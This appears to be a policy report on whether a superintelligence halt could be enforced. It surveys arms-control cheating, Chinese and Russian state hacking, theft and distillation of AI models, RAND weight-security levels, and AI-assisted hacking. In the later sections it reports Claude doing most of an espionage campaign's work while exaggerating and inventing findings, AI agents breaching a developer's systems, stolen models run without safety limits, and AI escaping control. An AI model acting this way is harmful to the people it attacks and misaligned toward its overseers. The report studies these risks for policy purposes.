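Arms control agreements have withstood a lot of cheating. By 2019 Russia reportedly had about 100 of the 9M729 missiles banned by the INF Treaty, compared with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union had destroyed under it. On those numbers Europe was still better off with the treaty, and the United States had time to leave it and develop missiles of its own. The Soviet biological weapons programme was larger and more dangerous, but it didn't decide the Cold War. A halt on superintelligence that was 95% effective might still fail completely, because one secret project could produce a superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage or escaped everyone's control, and no one could then restore the balance.

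In Gan's model, the leader has 12 months to catch a secret project at the start of a pause, and less later. The delays in the table are alarming by this standard. Washington denounced only one of the breaches that quickly, and Russia had committed that one in public. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because governments often know about a breach well before they announce it, as with the 9M729, and they had less reason to hurry than they would during a pause. But delays of five or six years are still far longer than 12 months.

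The Soviet case should also lower expectations of whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked in the biological weapons programme, and about 15 years passed before a senior insider defected and described its scale. A secret AI project would also have to hide its chips, which could give other countries another way to detect it.

In another respect, the earlier cases may make a halt look harder to achieve than it would be. States that hid missiles or poisons believed the weapons made them safer. A government that believed superintelligence would probably escape its control would have its own reason to comply, even without monitoring. No government had such a strong motive to comply with the earlier agreements. Even Soviet leaders who had seen anthrax escape from one of their laboratories could regard the leak as a local accident.

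## How capable are Chinese and Russian state hackers?

Under a halt, state hackers could look for a rival's secret AI projects, steal models or sabotage data centres. So far, Chinese hackers have broken into an enormous number of foreign networks and stayed in them for years, while Russian hackers have been more willing to cause damage. Most public information about these operations comes from Western governments and companies, and China and Russia deny nearly all of it.

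### Who does the hacking?

A state-sponsored operation is hacking by a government's own services or by others on its behalf. In China, the main services are the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which handles civilian intelligence, and the armed forces, which have had a separate Cyberspace Force since 2024. The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, also pursue critics of the Communist Party abroad.

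Private contractors do much of China's state hacking. The Justice Department (2025) charged eight employees of the company i-Soon and two police officers. It alleges that i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, and billed them between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It also alleges that a ministry sometimes ordered the hacking, while at other times i-Soon chose the victim and then looked for a buyer. The defendants are still at large, so no court has tested the charges. However, i-Soon's internal files, leaked in 2024, also show it selling hacking services to the Chinese police and state security.

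Beijing can receive stolen secrets that no official asked for. If Xi ordered an end to a particular kind of hacking, he would also have to restrain the companies that make money from it.

Russia's state hackers work for three main services. The SVR, the foreign intelligence service, specialises in quiet spying. The FSB is the domestic security service, but its Centre 16 also hacks foreign targets, including energy companies. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) describes the three known hacking units of the GRU, the military intelligence service. Unit 26165 spies and leaks what it steals, and Unit 74455, also called Sandworm, specialises in destructive attacks. Unit 29155, which Britain blames for the attempt to kill Sergei Skripal, has a newer hacking wing made up mainly of young recruits. The profile calls this wing "ill-disciplined and haphazard".

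Russia also tolerates criminal hackers who don't attack Russian targets, and sometimes uses them. According to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, Russian intelligence services have asked criminals to collect intelligence and have used passwords that criminals stole. Moscow can restrain these groups when it wants to. In January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 suspected members of the extortion group REvil at Washington's request, but this cooperation between the two governments collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

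### Espionage

Salt Typhoon is the name security companies use for Chinese hackers who break into telephone and internet companies. The hackers have been active since at least 2021. In the NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from the United States and 12 other countries described the hackers' work and linked them to three Chinese companies that serve the armed forces and the Ministry of State Security (MSS). The stolen data can help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world.

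US officials say the hackers targeted nine American telecom companies in 2024, including Verizon and AT&T, and stole call audio and many call records, according to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. The FBI later counted more than 200 American companies among the targets and said the campaign extended to 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). Some of these targets may not have been breached.

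The campaign has continued. The security company ESET found the group it calls FamousSparrow spying on Latin American countries from mid-2025 into 2026. TechRadar's *China's Salt Typhoon spotted probing Latin American government* treats FamousSparrow and Salt Typhoon as the same group, though security companies define the groups differently. In August 2026 a congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms still had equipment, data-centre space or network links in the United States. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of the firms' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. That doesn't prove the firm helped the hackers, since telecom networks carry other people's traffic.

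Salt Typhoon owes some of its success to poor defences. The 2025 advisory found that the hackers were very successful at exploiting publicly known weaknesses that their victims could have fixed. A report commissioned by a US government agency had warned in June 2022 that anyone could compromise the country's telecom networks from anywhere in the world. The agency kept the report from the public for four years.

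The SVR has broken into a much better defended target, Microsoft. In January 2024 the company disclosed that SVR hackers had been inside its corporate email since late November. They read messages belonging to senior executives and to security and legal staff, and Microsoft said they were at first looking for what the company knew about their group. Microsoft removed them but reported in March that they had used stolen information to reach some of its source code and internal systems. In April the US government told federal agencies that the hackers had also taken some of the agencies' correspondence with Microsoft. Microsoft found no sign that the hackers had compromised the systems it runs for customers. An AI company with fewer security staff than Microsoft would probably also struggle to keep the SVR out.

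Inspectors can also be targets. In April 2018 GRU officers travelled to The Hague to hack the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, while it was investigating the Salisbury poisoning. Dutch intelligence caught and expelled them. An agency that inspected data centres under a halt would hold secrets from every member and would have to expect similar hacking attempts.

### Theft of technology

Hackers who steal technology want designs and know-how that their country's companies or armed forces can use. In one of the few cases resolved in court, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two people in China between 2008 and 2014 to hack Boeing and other American defence contractors and steal data on the C-17 transport aircraft and fighter jets.

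In a newer case, the Justice Department alleges that two Chinese hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, broke into American technology companies, defence contractors, universities and others between 2013 and 2024 and sold what they stole. Only some of their customers had ties to the Chinese state. Xi's 2015 pledge against commercial hacking came partway through this period.

A stolen design doesn't always let a country catch up. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons depend on so much experience and industrial skill that imitators can't quickly build them, even with the plans. AI models may be different, because a thief with suitable chips can run stolen weights without understanding how they were trained.

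Russia steals technology too. In 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused SVR hackers of trying to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines. But Russia has fewer advanced companies than China that could use stolen designs, which may be why fewer Russian cases are publicly known.

### Prepositioning

Prepositioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure for use in a later conflict. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a US island territory with important military bases.

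*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that in May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By February 2024 three American agencies had judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt critical infrastructure, and had found signs that it had been inside some networks for at least five years. Their findings appear in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

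The agencies inferred this purpose because the hackers chose targets of little value to ordinary spies, kept renewing their access and otherwise did very little. But according to WaterISAC, an information-sharing group for the water industry, the security company Dragos found that the hackers had access to an electric and water utility for ten months and tried to steal specific data. Such data might interest a spy, though it could also help a saboteur, who would need to know how a utility works.

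The published evidence shows Volt Typhoon getting into networks more often than reaching the control systems that run physical machinery. CISA describes one confirmed case in which the hackers reached a control system and were in a position to reach a second. Shutting down a utility's pumps is much harder than getting into its office network, and no one has shown that Volt Typhoon could do it across the country.

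Around the start of 2024, American authorities disrupted a network that Volt Typhoon used to hide its activity, but the group carried on. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecom company Lumen, said it had notified hundreds of victims of the group's later activity, including water, energy, rail and aviation organisations and defence contractors. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) quotes the lead researcher's warning that this is not "a complete census". *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the hackers had also affected Energy Department facilities.

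Many of the places China has hacked are worth spying on anyway. But officials fear that China could also use its access to cut off power or ports, which might cause panic or delay American forces in a war (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*).

Russia has sought similar access. In 2022 American prosecutors unsealed charges accusing three officers of the FSB's Centre 16 of hacking energy companies around the world between 2012 and 2017. Western governments now blame Centre 16 for trying to cause real damage in Poland.

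### Sabotage

Russia has used hackers for sabotage more openly than any other large power. Britain attributes the first three attacks in the table to the GRU's Unit 74455, and Ukraine's security service blames the same unit for the fourth.

| Date | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Ukraine's electricity grid | 230,000 people lost power for one to six hours |
| December 2016 | Kyiv's electricity supply | A fifth of the city lost power for over an hour |
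| June 2017 | Ukrainian banks, energy companies and government bodies (the NotPetya attack) | Destroyed data and caused widespread damage in other countries |
| December 2023 | Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecom provider, with 24 million customers | Phone and internet service failed, for some customers for days |
| December 2025 | Polish wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants and a manufacturer | A short outage at one plant, but customers kept their heating |

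The attack on Poland took place on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity team, the attackers damaged equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms. The farms kept producing electricity, but operators could no longer control them remotely. The attackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but the plant's security software stopped them.

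CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that the attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people, and shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, and customers kept their heating.

The power outages hackers have caused so far have been brief. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours in 2015, and since 2022 Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than hackers have. NotPetya was much more costly. A former White House official put the worldwide damage at around $10 billion, mostly from companies losing the use of their computers rather than from physical destruction.

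### How do the two countries compare?

China probably has far more hackers than Russia. In 2024 the director of the FBI told Congress that Chinese hackers outnumbered the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to one. He was asking for funding at the time and didn't explain how he had counted, but China's use of contractors and the long lists of victims also suggest a huge effort.

China's hackers also recover quickly when someone exposes them. In September 2026 the United States seized parts of two systems belonging to QTFY, a group at a private Chinese company whose customers include the MSS and the armed forces. QTFY's targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Department of Energy, according to Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign*. This was the third American disruption of Chinese hacking infrastructure since December 2023. Uren (2026) points out in *China's Private-Sector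 Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that a related network more than doubled in size after the first disruption, and he expects the cycle of disruption and rebuilding to continue.

Russia accepts much more disruption from its cyber operations than China does. Its NotPetya attack spread far beyond Ukraine, and in another attack in 2017 the GRU hit Russia's own central bank and Russian news organisations. Russia is at war and has already lost most of its trade with the West, so it has less to lose by angering Western governments.

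There is no proven public case of Chinese state hackers cutting off power or water in the United States. This may be because Beijing is saving its access to these systems for a war over Taiwan, in which case its restraint could end suddenly. China also has more foreign trade to protect than Russia does.

Under a halt, China's hackers would be more useful than Russia's for finding a hidden American project, because they get into more networks and stay in them longer. Based on its record, Russia is more likely than China to sabotage a data centre in peacetime.

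### How good is the evidence?

Governments often rely on secret intelligence to establish who was behind a cyber operation, and security companies sell protection against the hackers they describe. Joint advisories are somewhat stronger evidence because agencies in several countries endorse them, but those countries are allies, and their agencies may rely on the same American or British intelligence.

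Experts who agree on which country was behind an attack may still disagree about which of its intelligence services was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attack on Poland to a group associated with the FSB's Centre 16, and Britain and the EU later blamed Centre 16 as well. But the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed it with moderate confidence to Sandworm, the GRU unit behind the attacks on Ukraine's grid, according to The Hacker News (2026). Official descriptions of the potential damage also differ. The UK government said the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, whereas CERT Polska wrote about their heating.

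Hackers also try to mislead investigators. When the GRU attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, it disguised its hackers as North Koreans and Chinese, according to the UK government's profile. A country that wanted to sabotage the halt might do the same to turn two of its members against each other.

Chinese officials have called the American claims about Volt Typhoon irresponsible and politically motivated, as Slovenske novice's *FBI* reported. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the attacks to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an admission, though the remarks were ambiguous.

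The biggest gap in the evidence is undetected operations. One network that served Chinese hackers ran for more than four years before the United States disrupted it, and QTFY has worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018. The public record covers only hackers who have been detected, so it may leave out the most capable ones.

### What China and Russia say about American hacking

China and Russia make accusations of their own against the United States. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that American agencies had invented the story of Volt Typhoon. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people who they said worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and had hacked the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October the MSS accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.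 Russia's FSB claimed in 2023 that the NSA had hacked thousands of iPhones in Russia. The Russian security company Kaspersky found the same spying on its employees' phones but didn't say who was responsible.

China claims that Volt Typhoon is an invention, which is hard to believe because several countries and many companies have investigated the group. China's accusations against the NSA are more plausible, although outsiders can't confirm most of them. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had broken into the Chinese company Huawei and that American intelligence services had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

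The United States also appears to do some of what it accuses China and Russia of doing. It reportedly attacked Iran's centrifuges, and in 2019 the New York Times reported that American hackers had placed potentially damaging software in Russia's electricity grid. Trump denied the report. In August 2026 his administration decided to recruit private companies to hack cybercriminals. China also uses contractors, but they mostly spy for the state.

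In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, put the United States alone in the top tier of cyber powers, with China and Russia in the second. That ranking is five years old and covers defence and industry as well as hacking. Even so, during a halt Chinese and Russian leaders would have good reason to assume that American hackers were already inside some of their networks.

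## What has been taken from AI developers, and what is a stolen model worth?

A state that wanted to cheat on a halt would gain most by stealing the weights of the strongest existing model, because a copy would replace the training that the halt forbids. No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. In the known cases, employees took designs, hackers read internal messages, and companies trained their own models on answers from a rival's model. The evidence is usually weakest on whether a state was involved.

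### Insiders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year from May 2022. In January 2026 a jury found that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, but nobody accused him of taking a model.

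While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job at the Chinese start-up Rongshu and then founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. According to one of its documents, Zhisuan only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform before adapting it to China.

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reasoning that the evidence didn't show Ding knew or intended at the time that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did apply to a Chinese state programme for recruiting talent, but only in late 2023, months after he finished copying the files to his account.

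On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing and that Washington had imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him. The theft is established, but the sanctions don't supply the proof of intent to help Beijing that the judge found missing, because Washington doesn't have to prove a case in court before it imposes them. A sentence of under a year may do little to deter an engineer who expects to make a fortune from stolen secrets.

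Russia has benefited from an insider too. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former employee of the chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing sensitive information to someone in Russia.

### Break-ins

Hackers have been stealing from chip companies for longer than from AI developers. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chinese hackers had spent more than two years inside NXP's network and taken chip designs. NXP said the breach had done it no material harm.

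The known break-ins at AI developers mostly involve people with no proven link to a state. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual and told neither the public nor the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later.

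In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview model using a contractor's access. They did so on the day Anthropic announced a limited release of the model. Access to a model is much less valuable than its weights, because the developer can end the access as soon as it notices the intrusion.

TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that AI agents run by Cathedral, a start-up that sells cyber services to the US government, reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages at Anthropic in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in Anthropic's systems. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity and that Cathedral didn't reach source code or model weights. It also says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did.

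A Trump administration official took the episode as a sign that China might not be far behind. That worry is reasonable for Anthropic's internal messages, which could contain research secrets. The episode is weaker evidence that the weights are at risk, because a sensible company guards them more closely than its salary records.

Hayes reports in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets* that OpenAI found a recording device hidden in an office room where staff held sensitive discussions, and that an engineer is accused of hiding it. The accusation doesn't by itself suggest that a foreign government was involved.

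### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a company needs a very large number of its answers, but no spy or break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on American models. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, and both American companies would gain if the US government acted against their Chinese rivals.

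In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The US agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, and that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

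The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. The advisory doesn't show that it is a state operation, since a government can know about a practice without ordering it, and these companies have strong commercial reasons to copy better models. Beijing could still stop much of it if it wanted to.

Some details in the advisory are also doubtful. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. DeepSeek may have used it for a later update, but the advisory doesn't mention one. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every item.

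The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. When DeepSeek published the figure, the company said it covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

DeepSeek said in 2025 that it hadn't deliberately trained the base model behind R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. China's embassy in Washington has called such accusations groundless. Distillation on this scale breaks the American companies' terms of use, but a customer who misuses answers still has to train his own model, which is usually weaker, because he hasn't taken the original.

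### What is established about Nvidia?

In autumn 2026, Swan, Haberman and colleagues reported in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She is not related to Jensen Huang, and was an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. The reporters' anonymous sources relied on classified surveillance.

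Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. On 1 December he testified under oath to members of Congress for nearly 12 hours. According to a lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang described a romantic relationship with Alice Huang and said he had left his phone and other devices in a room with her. He said he had no reason to believe anyone had taken anything from them. Two days later he told the Senate he had never given her confidential information.

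Nobody has publicly proved that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, and Beijing denies that she did. The US attorney general said in November that his department had reached no conclusion. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) cites a CNN report that officials disagree about how strong the evidence is. Nobody has shown that Nvidia lost any secrets, either. Its board said early in its investigation that it had no reason to believe any had been lost, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*.

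The separate question of whether Megaspeed smuggled chips may matter more for a halt. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation of the company, which denies wrongdoing. The news site The Information reported that the relationship between the two Huangs helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach China, but the report is unconfirmed. That would be about 240,000 chips at roughly $31,000 per H100, the price behind the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. The real number would be lower because newer chips cost more, but the estimate of 240,000 is close to the 300,000 chips that Plan A's tracking could miss worldwide.

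Nvidia has since said that it will require customers to use software that tracks its chips. Inspectors could use the software's records in a chip census if they had a way to check them independently.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A developer that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023, and an intelligence agency that learned of the theft by spying wouldn't want to reveal how it knew. Weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

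In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND proposed a scale of five security levels for how hard a developer's model weights are to steal. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Attacks it should withstand | Resources of a typical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
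| 3 | Organised crime and insiders | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Attackers at the top of the scale are much more likely to succeed than those at the bottom. For one kind of attack on the software that runs a model, RAND (2024) puts an amateur's chance of success below 20% and that of the most capable states above 80%. It lists 38 kinds of attack, so a developer that blocks one still has to defend against the others. Some of the protections at level 5 weren't yet feasible in 2024.

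Two people told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify this. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither had fully reached level 3.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic conceded that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said that no other leading developer's could either, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is stronger evidence of weak security than the anonymous ratings. OpenAI says it has many layers of protection and treats the security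 of its models as a priority.

Developers should be able to reach Level 3. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), another RAND report, lists 262 measures that a developer could put in place within six to 12 months. But a developer that took them all would still be vulnerable to the Chinese and Russian intelligence services that matter most for a halt.

Developers would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. Rosen acknowledges that this could slow their research. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres take years to build, while new models arrive within months. As long as companies are racing, each has a reason to put off security that would make it fall behind. Anne Neuberger, a former intelligence official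 at the US National Security Agency, thinks the government should require companies to do more.

### What does a thief gain in an open race?

A thief needs far less computing power to run a model than its developer needed to train it. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 16 H100s about 190 years at the speeds the MIRI draft assumes, but the same chips might be enough to run the finished model. Together they have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, needs about one terabyte at one byte per weight. The sizes of the leading American models are secret, and some may be larger.

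The thief can also train the model further for his own purposes. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* notes that he can run it without the safety limits the developer imposes on customers.

A thief needs many chips to use a stolen model on a large scale. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could hold 625 copies of a trillion-weight model, each working on many tasks at once. That would be plenty for a spy agency but not for an economy the size of China's. The leading American laboratories, with their sixteenfold advantage in compute, could run far more copies.

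A stolen model also goes out of date. Suppose a thief is L months behind and both sides progress at the same speed. The stolen model starts L months ahead of the thief's own best model, but this lead shrinks to zero over L months as the thief's models catch up. If a model that is six months ahead for two months counts as 12 units of benefit, the theft is worth L²/2 units in total. For a country seven months behind, which is roughly China's position, that is 24.5 units.

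Because L is squared, a state twice as far behind gains four times as much from a stolen model. Russia's own models are much further behind than China's, but Russia can download the models that Chinese companies publish, so its gain from theft depends on how far the best American model is ahead of the best free one. The United States can download the Chinese models too, so it has less reason to steal models from China. If Chinese companies stop publishing their weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship, theft becomes more attractive to both Russia and the United States.

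Research secrets stay useful longer than model weights. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and developers still build on it, while the transformer models trained a few years ago are obsolete. A thief can use a better training method in every model he builds afterwards. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind in methods, stealing all of them would be worth as much as having about 1.9 times as many chips for training (3^(7/12)). That would help a lot, though it wouldn't close a sixteenfold gap.

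Algorithmic secrets are also harder to guard than model weights, because an engineer can leave with a good idea in his head. RAND's security levels are about protecting weights. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, says that developers must be able to protect both their models and their algorithms. "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments," he said in November.

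Ding's files would have helped a company connect thousands of chips into a working supercomputer. That knowledge could stay useful for several generations of models, especially in a country trying to build large systems from its own chips.

### What changes under a halt?

When nobody trains better models, the thief's own models no longer catch up with the stolen one, at least while he keeps to the rest of the agreement. The benefit after T months is therefore L × T instead of L²/2. The table compares the two cases for a thief who is seven months behind. In both cases, he may need some time to get the model working.

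| Time before the stolen model is in use | Benefit in an open race | Benefit over a five-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 420 |
| 2 months | 12.5 | 406 |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 392 |

Over five years, the same theft is worth 17 times as much under a halt as in a race. A four-month delay wipes out most of its value in a race but hardly matters under a halt, when a thief could wait for the right insider or mistake.

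The thief could also build on the stolen model in secret. A follower that already has the leader's best model could start almost even with the leader, which would shorten the 12 months of warning in Gan's model. The warning time probably wouldn't fall to zero, because having a model isn't enough to know how to train a better one. It would be shortest if the thief stole both the weights and the research secrets.

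Small clusters would be enough for some of this work. With 16 unmonitored H100s, a thief could reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training of existing models in about ten weeks. Better methods would make a larger project easier to hide, because it would need fewer chips. With the seven-month advantage in the earlier example, 5,300 H100s could do the work of 10,000, and satellites couldn't reliably find them. A secret programme could also achieve more if the stolen model was good at AI research, and the models available to steal will be more capable if a halt begins later.

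Distillation would be less of a danger. A company could still collect answers from existing American models, but the halt would limit its ability to train its own model on them. The American models would also have stopped improving, so distillation would help China catch up with them, but would help it much less to surpass them.

Under a halt, developers could spend a year on security without falling behind in a race, which would remove the main argument against stricter measures. But companies would still want to serve customers from data centres around the world, and each copy of the weights is another target. Developers would also have to protect the weights for longer, because a model stolen after ten years could still be the best in the world, whereas in a race it would be obsolete. If the chance of a theft were 5% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 40% over ten years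 and 64% over twenty.

Governments would therefore need to secure the strongest models before a halt began, when developers are busiest and least willing to slow down. If China or Russia has already copied one, governments can't get it back by improving security. They can't find it with a chip census either, because the whole model may fit on a single portable drive.

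## What does advanced AI change in state hacking?

A state's cyber operations have always depended on how many skilled hackers it has. AI models can now do much of the work, so an intelligence service can attack more targets with the same staff, and a weaker service can carry out operations it previously lacked the skill for. The evidence comes from campaigns that companies and governments have detected, and from tests in which models attack simulated networks.

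### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company has "high confidence" in this attribution. The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It banned the accounts over the ten days after it noticed the hackers.

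Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the hackers had to check Claude's findings, which it often exaggerated and sometimes invented.

Outsiders doubted the report. Anthropic did not publish the evidence for its attribution or the technical data other companies would need to look for the same hackers. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without evidence others could verify. China denied involvement. Anthropic can observe how its customers use Claude, so its account of what the model did is more reliable than its claim about who gave the orders. The 80% to 90% figure is still hard to interpret,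 because choosing a target requires a lot of judgement even though it takes little time.

### Russian use

Public reports from 2024 and 2025 describe Russian hackers using AI in more modest ways. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI said that hackers from the GRU's Unit 26165 had used language models to research satellite and radar technology, possibly for the war in Ukraine. Microsoft had not yet seen any significant attack that relied on the models it monitored.

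In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber response team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had used Qwen, an open-weight Alibaba model that anyone can download, to try to steal documents from Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA attributed the attack to Unit 26165 with moderate confidence. Google later said the hackers' malware was the first it had seen query a language model during a live operation.

Ukraine's communications security service counted 3,018 cyber incidents in the first half of 2025, up from 2,575 in the previous six months. It found signs that AI had written some of the malware. This evidence doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the number of attacks in a war can rise for many reasons.

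### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

In July 2026, a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a free tool that lets AI models test the security of computer networks. Hackers were using it against real targets by August. The FBI warned in November that some attackers had gained extensive control of a network in under three hours, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reported. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI found that attackers mostly used it with Chinese models. The engineer, who denies any part in the attacks, withdrew the tool in October, but copies continue to spread.

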